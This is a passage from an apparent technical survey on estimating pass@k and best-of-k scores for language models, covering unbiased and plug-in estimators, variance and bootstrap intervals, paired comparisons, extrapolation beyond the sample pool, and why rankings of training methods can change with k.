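When k divides n, we can prove the bound by cutting the pool into n/k separate groups of k answers. The average of their highest rewards has variance $(k/n)\sigma_k^2$, and the average over all subsets has no larger variance. For other values of n, the bound follows from Ferguson's formula and the inequality $\sigma_c^2 \le (c/k)\,\sigma_k^2$. To prove the inequality, we split the variance of the highest reward into non-negative parts due to single answers, pairs, triples and so on. Any c of the k answers contain $\binom{c}{j}$ of the $\binom{k}{j}$ groups of size j, and that share is at most c/k. Two random subsets have $k^2/n$ answers in common on average, so the average of c/k is k/n, which gives the bound.

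In large pools, Ferguson shows, the variance approaches $k^2\sigma_1^2/n$. For pass@k this is $k^2p(1-p)^{2k-1}/n$. Dividing it by the variance from separate groups gives

$$\frac{kp(1-p)^{k-1}}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

which is the chance that a group with at least one correct answer has exactly one. At k = 5 this ratio is 0.98 for p = 0.01, 0.61 for p = 0.2 and 0.16 for p = 0.5. On a problem that the model almost never solves, separate groups are therefore nearly as good as all subsets, because each success usually has a group to itself. On easier problems several correct answers often land in the same group, where the extra ones add nothing to the score.

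### In what sense the estimator is the best

The average over all subsets has the least variance of any unbiased estimate, including those that do not use groups. This follows from Halmos (1946), *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, which proved that only one unbiased estimate gives the same result whatever the order of the sample, and that this estimate has the least variance. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, defined the U-statistic and credited Halmos with the optimality result. He also proved that, for a fixed k, the distribution of the estimate approaches a normal curve as the pool grows, provided the highest of k rewards has a finite variance.

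For right-or-wrong tasks the proof of optimality is short. An estimate that does not depend on the order of the answers can depend only on c, the number of correct ones. Suppose two such estimates are both unbiased, and let d(c) be the difference between them. Its expected value must be zero for every p:

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n} d(c)\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c} = 0$$

Dividing by $(1-p)^n$ turns the left side into a polynomial in $p/(1-p)$ with coefficients $d(c)\binom{n}{c}$. A polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients, so the two estimates are identical. Averaging any order-dependent unbiased estimate over all orders gives this same estimate, and averaging cannot raise the variance.

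For graded rewards, the result assumes that we know almost nothing about how the rewards are distributed. With more knowledge, we could do better. For example, if we knew that rewards were spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum, we could multiply the highest reward in the pool by $\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n}$. This estimator is also unbiased, and it has a lower variance than the average over subsets for every k below n. With real graders, we seldom have a reason to assume such a convenient distribution.

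### The plug-in estimate is too low

The function $(1-x)^k$ curves upward when k is at least 2. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of such a function is at least its value at the average, so

$$E[(1-\hat p)^k] \ge (1-p)^k$$

and the plug-in estimate $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ is too low on average unless p is 0 or 1. For k = 2 the shortfall is the variance of $\hat p$, which is p(1 − p)/n. When p = 0.5, it shrinks from 0.125 with two answers to 0.025 with ten. The same model therefore looks better when we evaluate it with a larger pool, as Chen and colleagues warn.

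The bias can also reverse a comparison between training methods. Suppose method A solves the same 70% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while method B has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Their true pass@2 scores are 0.70 and 0.75. With two answers per problem, the plug-in estimate is exactly right for A, because its results never vary, but averages only 0.625 for B, so A appears to be ahead. The bias lowers the score of the method whose results vary more between attempts, even though that variation is what makes additional attempts useful.

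A plug-in estimate exists for graded rewards too. We draw k answers from the pool, returning each one before the next draw, and take the highest reward. All k draws have rank i or lower with probability $(i/n)^k$, so the expected highest reward is

$$\hat V_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i^k-(i-1)^k}{n^k}\,r_{(i)}$$

For the rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and k = 2, the weights are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the estimate is 0.628. The average of the larger reward in each pair, over all pairs, is 0.67.

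The missing 0.042 comes from repeated draws. In 5 of the 25 possible draws, the same answer comes up twice, and two copies of an answer are no better than one. The plug-in estimate is therefore a weighted average of the best-of-2 and best-of-1 estimates, 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.628. In general, it is a weighted average of $\hat B_1, \dots, \hat B_k$, where the weight on $\hat B_j$ is the chance that k draws contain j different answers. These estimates never fall as j grows, because removing an answer from a subset cannot raise its highest reward, so the plug-in estimate is never above the unbiased one.

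The same calculation shows that the bias shrinks slowly as the pool grows. With k = 100, the draws contain on average only 79 different answers from a pool of 200, and 91 from a pool of 500. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

Tang and colleagues prove the inequality in a different way, by comparing the combined weights of the lowest j answers. Without repeats this combined weight is

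$$\frac{\binom{j}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{j-i}{n-i}$$

for j of at least k. Each factor is at most j/n, so the product is at most $(j/n)^k$, the combined weight with repeats. The plug-in estimate puts at least as much weight on the lowest j answers, whatever j is, and so it can't be higher.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) derive both formulas by counting and add a third, which allows repeats but ignores the order of the draws. In the example with five rewards, this gives 15 equally weighted pairs, ten of two different answers and five of an answer with itself. Repeats make up a third of these pairs instead of a fifth, so the estimate drops to 0.60. They prove that this third formula is at least as biased as the plug-in estimate.

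### Why a biased estimate can still be closer

Halmos's theorem compares unbiased estimates only with each other. The lecture notes *Unbiased Estimation* point out that no estimate can have the smallest mean squared error in every situation. For example, no other estimate can beat a formula that always returns 0.7 when the true score is 0.7.

On a single problem with p = 0.2, n = 10 and k = 5, the plug-in estimate has a slightly lower mean squared error than the unbiased estimator, 0.081 compared with 0.083. Mean squared error is variance plus the square of the bias. The plug-in estimate is biased, averaging 0.594 instead of 0.672, but its variance is only 0.074.

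Using a whole benchmark changes the result, because averaging over problems reduces noise but not bias. With 164 problems of this kind, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 0.023 for the unbiased estimator and 0.082 for the plug-in estimate. Dodge and colleagues recommend the plug-in estimate based on simulations, but they were comparing a single search over training settings per model, with no large set of problems to average over. The case for the unbiased estimator is much stronger for language-model benchmarks with a hundred or more prompts.

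### Random resampling adds noise

We could also draw m random subsets from the pool and average their highest rewards. This is unbiased, but the choice of subsets adds noise of its own. If we draw the subsets independently of each other, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B_k) + \frac{\sigma_k^2-\mathrm{Var}(\hat B_k)}{m}$$

In the running example, this is 0.220 for one subset, 0.097 for ten and 0.085 for a hundred, approaching the exact formula's 0.083. Two people who resample the same pool will also report slightly different scores unless they use the same random seed.

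Resampling saves little computation, since the exact formula needs only a sort and a weighted sum. Parmas and colleagues timed a longer calculation of the same type, which also computes a training signal for each answer, and it took about a millisecond for around 10,000 rewards. Resampling is worse still if the same answer can appear twice in a subset, because the average then approaches the plug-in estimate, and drawing more subsets does not remove that estimate's bias.

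### When k is close to the pool size

At k = n the estimate is still unbiased, but it is only the pool's highest reward, with nothing left to average. The variance bound does not guarantee any reduction here either, since k/n is 1. At k = n − 1 the estimate depends only on the top two answers, with weights of (n − 1)/n and 1/n. For a right-or-wrong task with one correct answer in the pool, the estimate is k/n, so when k is close to n, a single lucky answer can move it from 0 almost to 1.

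Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report best-of-30 scores from pools of 30. Each prompt contributes only its highest reward, so the only averaging is over prompts and, for two of their benchmarks, over four repeated evaluations. Scores at k = 3 or k = 5 from the same pools make much better use of each prompt's answers.

Pitcan (2017) restates an inequality of Hoeffding's from 1963 that puts a limit on the error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error for one prompt is at most

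$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\lfloor n/k\rfloor}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $\lfloor n/k\rfloor$ is the number of whole separate groups that fit in the pool. With 200 answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.10 at k = 1, 0.30 at k = 10 and 0.96 at k = 100. The last figure is useless for a score that must lie between 0 and 1. The inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of rewards, so actual errors are often much smaller, but a pool that is ample for pass@1 may be thin for pass@100.

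Error bars are harder to compute in this range too. A common method, the bootstrap, measures uncertainty by drawing new pools from the observed one with replacement. These pools can't contain a reward above the highest one observed, although new answers from the model might earn one. Tang and colleagues prove that if the observed pool lacks the best reward the model can produce, the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative probabilities of the maximum approaches 1, the largest possible value, as n and k grow.

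### When k is larger than the pool

Ferguson defines the degree of a quantity as the smallest sample size that allows an unbiased estimate of it. Walder and Karkhanis's polynomial argument shows that pass@k has degree k. An unbiased estimate for graded rewards also requires at least k answers, because a formula that works for all reward distributions must also work for rewards of 0 and 1.

The plug-in formula still gives an estimate when k is larger than n, but a single correct answer can change that estimate drastically. With 50 answers, the plug-in estimate of pass@100 is 0 if none is correct and 0.87 if one is.

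### Answers that depend on each other

The proofs rely on two properties of independent answers: any k of them are equivalent to k new ones, and every order is equally likely. The three-answer chains of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues have neither property, because each answer can depend on the ones before it. For these chains, the average over subsets can be far from what a single run achieves.

For example, suppose every chain of three answers contains exactly one correct answer, in a random position. A user who runs the model once and can recognise a correct answer always succeeds. If the three answers come from three different chains, at least one is correct with probability $1-(2/3)^3 = 0.704$. The pool of 30 always has ten correct answers, so the method used in the paper's tables, which ignores chains, estimates pass@3 as 0.719.

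Suppose instead that each chain repeats one answer three times, and that the answer is correct in a third of chains. One run now succeeds with probability 0.333, down from 1, but the estimate used in the tables still averages 0.673. The estimate stays close to 0.704 in both cases because most subsets of three contain answers from three different chains. It is therefore a poor measure of how well the answers in a chain complement each other.

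The paper's scaling plots use a method that keeps chains whole. At k = 3, this method would correctly average 1 in the first example and 0.333 in the second. At k = 1 and k = 2, it gives the expected best of k answers picked at random from one chain.

For methods that sample single answers, such as GRPO, the plots group consecutive answers in threes. The answers are independent, so grouping them causes no bias, but it makes the estimate somewhat less precise. At k = 3 the estimate averages over ten separate groups instead of all 4,060 subsets, and at k = 6 it averages over 45 pairs of groups instead of all 593,775.

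Dependence also affects the error bars. If every chain repeats a single answer, a pool of 30 answers from ten chains contains only ten independent results. The variance of the estimated pass@1 is then p(1 − p)/10, three times what the usual formula gives for 30 answers, and the bound of k/n no longer holds. To measure the uncertainty correctly, we have to compare or resample whole chains rather than individual answers.

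## Simulations of estimation error and wrong rankings

Proving that the average over all subsets is unbiased does not establish how large its errors are or how often they put the worse of two methods first. The first simulations to measure this came from research on hyperparameter search, where the pool consists of training runs and the reward is validation accuracy.

### Training runs as samples

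Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (*Show Your Work*, 2019) trained 50 logistic regression models and 50 convolutional neural networks (CNNs) to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten runs, and the CNN did with more. They used the plug-in estimate and made no claims for k larger than the number of runs.

Tang and colleagues tested the plug-in estimate on simulated populations with known true scores. They built one population by smoothing the results of 145 runs of a multilayer perceptron, a simple network, and another by smoothing the results of 152 runs of an LSTM, a network that reads text in order. With pools of 25 and k between 20 and 25, the average plug-in estimate was higher for the perceptron, although the LSTM's true score was higher. The LSTM was harder to tune, so its results varied more and the bias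 affected its estimate more.

They also counted how often the plug-in estimate fell below the true score in pools of 50, and this share rose quickly with k. They expected an unbiased estimator to fall below the true score half the time, but that holds only if high and low errors are equally common. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten answers will all be wrong 90% of the time, and the unbiased estimate of pass@1 will then be 0, which is too low.

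Tang and colleagues' results on confidence intervals are more worrying. A method for building 95% confidence intervals should capture the true value in 95% of experiments. They used the bootstrap, and by k = 20 their intervals captured the true best-of-k score only about 70% of the time.

### When the biased estimate ranks better

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues replied by comparing three estimators: the unbiased one, the plug-in estimate, and a third that allows repeats but ignores the order of the draws. They simulated 10,000 pools of 30 scores from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.07, cut off at 0 and 1. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and the third had the lowest variance but the most bias. The plug-in estimate had the lowest mean squared error, and the differences grew with k.

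By a rough calculation for k = 30, the true score is about 0.743 and the plug-in estimate averages about 0.729. The unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.035, so for a single pool it is reasonable to accept a bias of 0.014 in exchange for less variance. Averaging over 100 such prompts would reduce the unbiased estimator's typical error to about 0.0035, but the plug-in estimator's would stay near 0.014.

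Their second experiment, on rankings, used 100 real training runs of a CNN and 100 of a bag-of-embeddings model, which ignores word order. For each pool size from 15 to 30, they drew 50,000 smaller pools from these runs and counted how often each estimator ranked the bag-of-embeddings model higher, which they treated as the wrong answer. The unbiased estimator made this mistake more often than the other two.

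The reference ranking conflicts with the paper's appendix. The paper states that the CNN leads at every k up to 100, but the appendix lists a best accuracy of 41.3 for the CNN and 42.7 for the other model. At k = 100 the unbiased estimate equals the best accuracy, so the ranking and these figures cannot both be right. The CNN may still have been the better model for k between 15 and 30, the range used in the test.

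The larger limitation is that k always equals the pool size. The unbiased estimator then uses only the highest score, while the plug-in estimate also uses the others. The table shows the weights on the top three scores in a pool of 30.

| k | Estimator | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Unbiased | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | Plug-in | 0.638 | 0.235 | 0.084 |
| 5 | Unbiased | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.123 |
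| 5 | Plug-in | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

At k = 5 the two estimators are almost the same, so neither can rank two single pools much better than the other. Dodge and colleagues' curves from the full 100 runs are also very similar for all three estimators.

For right-or-wrong answers to a single problem, both estimates depend only on the number of correct answers, and neither falls as that number rises. With pools of equal size, the estimates can rank two models differently only when the unbiased estimate gives a tie. At n = k = 10, a model with one correct answer ties with a model with nine, because both get an estimate of 1. At n = 50 and k = 5, models with different counts tie only if both have at least 46 correct answers.

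The objection therefore applies when each method has a single pool and k is close to n. It matters little for a benchmark with many prompts and pools several times larger than k, where bias is the bigger problem. Chen and colleagues warn about the plug-in estimate's bias in an appendix, where they add that the unbiased estimator has at most slightly more variance when the pool is small.

### Noise from answers and noise from problems

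A benchmark score has two sources of noise, whichever estimator we use. The model might have given different answers to the same problems, and the benchmark's creators might have chosen different problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive how they combine. For a best-of-k score averaged over M independently chosen problems,

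$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau_k^2 + \bar v_k}{M}$$

where $\tau_k^2$ is the variance of the true best-of-k score from problem to problem, and $\bar v_k$ is the average variance of the estimate on a fixed problem. More answers per problem reduce only $\bar v_k$. More problems reduce both parts.

Suppose method A has a success rate of 0.05 on half of all problems and 0.5 on the other half. We estimate its pass@5 from 100 random problems with ten answers each. The true pass@5 is 59.7%, and the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is 4.3 percentage points. Unlimited answers per problem would reduce the standard error only to 3.7 points, while using 200 problems with ten answers each would reduce it to 3.0.

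If we care only about these 100 problems, the standard error is 2.1 points, because the choice of problems is not a source of error. To claim that a training method makes models better at programming, we need to use the full 4.3 points, which includes the error from the choice of problems.

### Comparing two methods on the same problems

When we compare two methods, much of the noise from the choice of problems cancels because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. We should therefore use a paired comparison, subtracting the scores problem by problem before measuring the noise. Suppose method B matches A on the easier problems but has a success rate of 0.08 on the harder ones, which gives it a lead of 5.7 points in pass@5. The standard error of the difference is as follows.

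| Comparison | 10 answers per problem | 50 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 5.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Paired | 3.2 points | 1.5 points |

Extra answers barely reduce the error in the unpaired comparison, because most of that error comes from the choice of problems. In the paired comparison, most of the remaining noise comes from the answers, so a larger pool of answers cuts the error by more than half. A difference needs to be roughly twice its standard error before we can rule out chance with 95% confidence, and B's lead passes that test only in the bottom right cell.

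Wang finds the same pattern in real evaluations, mostly of single-sample scores. If we compare two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems, unpaired and with one answer per problem, they must differ by 11 points to pass the significance test. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compares two training runs from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The paired difference is 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 when Wang averages each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

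The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the paired difference without a variance formula:

```
paired_bootstrap(A, B, repeats):
    # A[i] and B[i] are the unbiased best-of-k
    # estimates of the two methods on problem i
    d[i] = A[i] - B[i] for each of the M problems
    do this `repeats` times:
        draw M problems from the M, with replacement
        record the average of d over the drawn problems
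    return the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the record
```

This procedure avoids the failure that Tang and colleagues found when they resampled within a single pool to learn about its maximum, because it leaves every pool intact and resamples the problems whose estimates are averaged. It needs no separate step for answer noise, which each problem's estimate already includes. Resampling answers within a problem as well would bring back the plug-in estimate's bias.

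Some researchers resample answers but keep the problems fixed, which measures only the uncertainty about scores on this particular benchmark. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists both options and suggests ranking models by the lower end of their intervals when scores are nearly tied. That rule is a cautious way to choose a model to deploy, but the paired interval is more informative for comparing training methods, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one method is clearly better on the same problems.

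The random seed used in training is a third source of noise, because it affects the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model samples and learns from. Two runs of the same method can therefore produce models with different true scores. Wang points out that repeating the run with different seeds can measure this noise, but resampling one model's answers cannot. If the seed shifts each method's pass@5 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the smallest standard error in the table rises from 1.5 to 3.2 points, and B's lead no longer passes the test. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained one model per method, so an interval computed from their pools would apply to those two models, not to GRPO and VPO in general.

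### Bayesian estimates

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the single-sample success rate. They begin with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any answers arrive. After c correct answers out of n, the estimate for a problem is

$$m = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

with variance $m(1-m)/(n+3)$. Averaging m over the problems gives the score, and the variances give a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability under the prior. With equal pools, this score ranks models in exactly the same order as plain accuracy. The interval covers only answer noise, because it describes success rates on the given problems.

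A simulation tested how many answers each score needs to produce a stable ranking. In it, 11 artificial models answered 30 questions with known success rates, up to 80 times each. The Bayesian score's ranking matched the true ranking after fewer answers than the rankings from pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. A second test used real models and four mathematics contests. On HMMT 2025, the ranking of 11 models settled after an average of 44 answers per question with the Bayesian score, compared with about 70 with the best of the three pass@k scores. On BrUMO 2025, it settled after 27 with the Bayesian score and 49 with the best pass@k score. On AIME 2025, the ranking had not settled after 80 answers.

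Every ranking here was compared with the ranking by average accuracy, which is the single-sample score, so these results do not show that pass@k is a poor measure of best-of-k performance. If a model truly ranks higher on pass@8 than on pass@1, even a perfect estimate of pass@8 would count as an error. A fair test would compare each pass@k ranking with the pass@k ranking from a much larger pool.

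Pass@k has a closed-form variance, although Hariri and colleagues also write that it doesn't. Ferguson's formula gives one, and Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact expression for the variance of the unbiased estimator. Hariri and colleagues are right that comparing close models takes many answers, but this applies to single-sample scores too. Two of the artificial models had average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621. The Bayesian score ranked them correctly 84% of the time with 80 answers per question, and needed about 200 to reach 95%.

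We could apply the same prior to pass@k, but for large k the prior would largely determine the estimate. After ten wrong answers in ten samples, the uniform prior implies an expected pass@100 of 0.90, because success rates of a few percent remain quite plausible under it. A useful prior has to come from the other problems in the benchmark.

### Predicting scores beyond the pool

No unbiased estimate exists when k is larger than n, so any prediction needs an assumption about how success rates vary across problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of correct answers most likely. The predicted score is then

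$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

The shape of the distribution of success rates near zero matters most for pass@100. With α = 1 and β = 4, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@100 is 0.96. With α = 0.25 and β = 1, pass@1 is still 0.20, but pass@100 is 0.71 because many more problems have success rates close to zero.

Earlier work often fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and extended it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues show that this fails because the points on the curve all come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and their variances differ. The line can also predict a pass@k above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

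They add a rule for allocating a limited budget of attempts. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties broken by fewest attempts. The pool size then depends on the rewards, so the ordinary unbiased estimator can't be used, but the beta fit remains valid.

The method was tested on recorded data with 10,000 attempts per problem from programming contests, mathematics problems and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where "success" means that the model's safeguards failed. In one comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem. The beta fit with adaptive sampling came closest to the true curve, while the straight-line method was often far off and an earlier beta method underestimated the curve at large k.

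The paper also reports a simulation with 64 problems and only 256 attempts. The mean squared error at k = 1,000 was 0.000017 with equal attempts per problem and 0.000006 with adaptive sampling. However, the simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is a beta distribution, so the method's beta assumption was exactly right. The assumption is less suitable when some problems are impossible for the model, because a fitted beta distribution always implies that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, even if the model can never solve half the benchmark.

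Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions. They tested it on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded answers per problem, giving each estimator only some of the answers. One of their measures is the average of pass@1 through pass@k. The table shows the average error in estimating it, in percentage points, when k was larger than the number of answers the estimator was given.

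| Benchmarks | Problems in each | Plug-in | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests, 2024–25 | 30 | 3.24 | 2.21 |
| Five mathematics contests, 2025–26 | 30–53 | 2.38 | 2.06 |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 4.64 | 0.38 |

The mixture was much better with thousands of problems but only modestly better with a few dozen, because so few problems give little information about the shape of the distribution. When the pool held at least k answers, the unbiased estimator beat the mixture in all six comparisons, across three collections and two measures. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the unbiased estimator when k is no larger than the pool, and the mixture when k is larger.

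They also computed confidence intervals for 20 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using five answers per problem. Every interval contained the score computed from all 80 answers per problem. This is an easy test, because the intervals allow for a different choice of problems, but the 80-answer score used the same 30. For pass@60, the intervals were 25 points wide on average, too wide to separate methods with similar scores.

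Small pools are especially likely to miss a crossover at large k. With a pool of five samples, a model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all five 95% of the time, and its results will then look the same as those of a model that can never solve it. The first model's pass@100 on that problem is 0.63, while the second's is 0.

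## Mathematical reasons why the two scores can disagree

Estimation errors can put two training methods in the wrong order, but their true order can also change with k. On right-or-wrong tasks, the true order changes only when some problems are harder than others, but with graded rewards it can change even on a single prompt.

### Right-or-wrong tasks

On one problem, pass@k rises with the single-sample success rate p, so the method with the higher p leads at every k. With two problems, the lead can change as k grows. Suppose method A solves the first problem with probability 0.9 and never solves the second, while method B solves them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3.

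| k | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.877 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.983 |

A gains little from extra attempts because it usually solves the first problem in one attempt and can't solve the second at all. B gains on both problems.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give limits on how far the two scores can diverge. If $J_1$ is a model's pass@1 on a benchmark and $J_k$ is its pass@k, then

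$$J_1 \le J_k \le 1-(1-J_1)^k$$

A model reaches the lower limit if it solves each problem either always or never, and the upper limit if it has the same success rate on every problem. With a pass@1 of 0.35, method B's pass@2 can be at most 0.578, and it is close to that limit because the method's two success rates are nearly equal.

If we sort both methods' success rates from lowest to highest and A's rate is at least as high as B's at every position, then A's pass@k is at least as high as B's at every k. A crossover therefore requires each method to have the higher rate at some position in the sorted lists.

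The scores of methods A and B can cross more than once as k increases. If A solves three problems with probabilities 0.9, 0.02 and 0.02, and B solves them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0, then A leads at k = 1, B leads from k = 2 to k = 34, and A leads again from k = 35. An evaluation that stopped at k = 32 would miss the second crossover.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use two-problem curves to explain disputed reports that RLVR raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. They infer that training pushed some success rates towards 1 and reduced others. Part of this follows from the formula, since pass@k can fall only if the success rate falls on at least one problem, but the formula does not imply that training must have this effect. They also consider a problem with five independent steps. If training raises the success rate per step from 0.3 to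 0.7, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.0024 to 0.168, and pass@10 rises from 0.02 to 0.84. Greater reliability on simple steps can therefore raise pass@k at large k too.

### Hard problems at large k

The average of $(1-p)^k$ over problems is the share that remains unsolved after k attempts. As k grows, the problems with the lowest success rates account for a growing part of this share. On a fixed benchmark, the method whose lowest per-problem success rate is higher therefore has the better best-of-k score once k is large enough.

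For a large collection of problems, we can describe the success rates by a probability density. Suppose that near p = 0 this density is close to $Cp^{b-1}$, so that a smaller b means more nearly unsolvable problems. For large k, only small values of p matter, and for these $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$. Hence

$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx C\int_0^\infty p^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

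where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this power law by a similar change of variable. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the condition on the density is both sufficient and necessary for a power law with exponent b. If nearly unsolvable problems are much rarer than any power of p would imply, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the unsolved share can shrink faster than any power of k.

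The method with the larger b has the higher pass@k once k is large enough, even if its pass@1 is much lower. For example, suppose method A's success rates have density $0.5p^{-1/2}$, which gives b = 1/2 and a pass@1 of 0.33, and method B's success rates have density $4(1-p)^3$, which gives b = 1 and a pass@1 of 0.20. B overtakes A at k = 13, and at k = 100 B's pass@k is 0.96 and A's is 0.91.

### Graded rewards on a single prompt

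Suppose one model's answers always earn a reward of 0.7, while another's earn rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second model's best-of-k score is k/(k + 1), which is 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75 for k = 1, 2 and 3, so it overtakes the first model at k = 3. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the lead changes at k = 2. One model has an average reward of 6 and the other an average of 5, but their best-of-2 scores are 6 and 7.5. This would happen if the first model always earned 6 and the second earned 0 or 10 with equal probability.

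The two scores can disagree even on a single prompt because the best-of-k score adds up pass@k over all reward thresholds, so each threshold acts like a separate right-or-wrong task. The constant model passes every threshold below 0.7 and fails every one above, much as method A nearly always solves one problem and never solves the other. The second model passes threshold t with probability 1 − t, so it has some chance at every threshold below 1.

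Parmas and colleagues give a formula that covers both cases. Let Q(u) be the reward that a fraction u of answers fall below. Then

$$B_k = \int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,Q(u)\,du$$

At k = 1, every part of the distribution has equal weight. As k grows, the weight moves towards the top of the distribution, u = 1. If one model has the higher Q(u) at every u, it scores higher at every k.

If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

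$$B_k = \mu + \sigma m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is 0 at k = 1, 0.56 at k = 2, 1.16 at k = 5, 1.54 at k = 10 and 2.51 at k = 100. If model B has the lower mean but the larger spread, it leads when

$$m_k > \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma_B-\sigma_A}$$

For instance, if A and B have means of 1.0 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8, the right side is 1, and B overtakes A at k = 4. Because $m_k$ grows slowly, tripling the gap in means would delay the crossover until k is above 400.

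The rule can fail for other distributions, even when we know the mean and standard deviation. Suppose one model scores 0.95 a tenth of the time and 0.45 otherwise, while another scores 0.55 nine-tenths of the time and 0.05 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.15, and the same best-of-2 score. Yet at k = 10 the first model scores 0.78 and the second 0.55, because rare excellent answers raise a best-of-k score while rare terrible ones hardly affect it.

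### What diversity can and cannot mean

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that when the k answers are independent, pass@k depends only on the success rate on each problem. It therefore doesn't measure how varied the answers are, although researchers often attribute a high pass@k to diversity. If two models each solve a problem 30% of the time, one always with the same proof and the other with a new proof each time, their pass@k is identical at every k. For graded rewards, two models with the same distribution of rewards on every prompt have the same best-of-k scores, however different their texts are.

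Varied texts can still help indirectly by changing the success rates. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark require algebra and half require geometry, and a model can't distinguish the two kinds. If it always uses algebra, it solves every algebra problem and no geometry problems, so its pass@1 and pass@2 are both 0.5. If it picks an approach at random for each answer, its success rate is 0.5 on every problem, so its pass@1 is still 0.5 but its pass@2 is 0.75. The random choice helps because it evens out the success rates, which varying only the wording of the algebra would not do.

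Rath and colleagues tested whether pass@k detects a real difference in diversity. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, using either GRPO or fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answer. Across three runs of each method, GRPO made the answers less varied by all three main measures, while fine-tuning made them more varied. Even among correct answers, the share of distinct three-word sequences was 15% lower for GRPO. The pass@k scores were as follows.

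| Method | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.634 | 0.914 | 0.969 |
| Fine-tuning on shortest correct answers | 0.571 | 0.910 | 0.972 |

Only the difference in pass@1 was statistically clear, and it favoured the method with less varied answers. At larger values of k, the test could have missed differences of two or three points, and both methods also scored close to the maximum. But on harder problems, where pass@16 stayed below 0.67, the methods again became statistically indistinguishable once k reached 4.

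For independent answers, "diversity" can therefore explain a best-of-k score only if it means evenly distributed success rates across problems or a wide spread of rewards on a prompt. When answers depend on each other, as in the three-answer chains of Vector Policy Optimization, the text of the answers can also matter because a later answer can avoid an earlier mistake.

### How the training objective weights problems

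Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along the gradient of a score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For one problem, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

where ∇p is the gradient of the single-sample score. The two gradients point the same way and differ only in size. The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the chance that the other k − 1 answers are all wrong, which is the only case in which one more correct answer changes the result.

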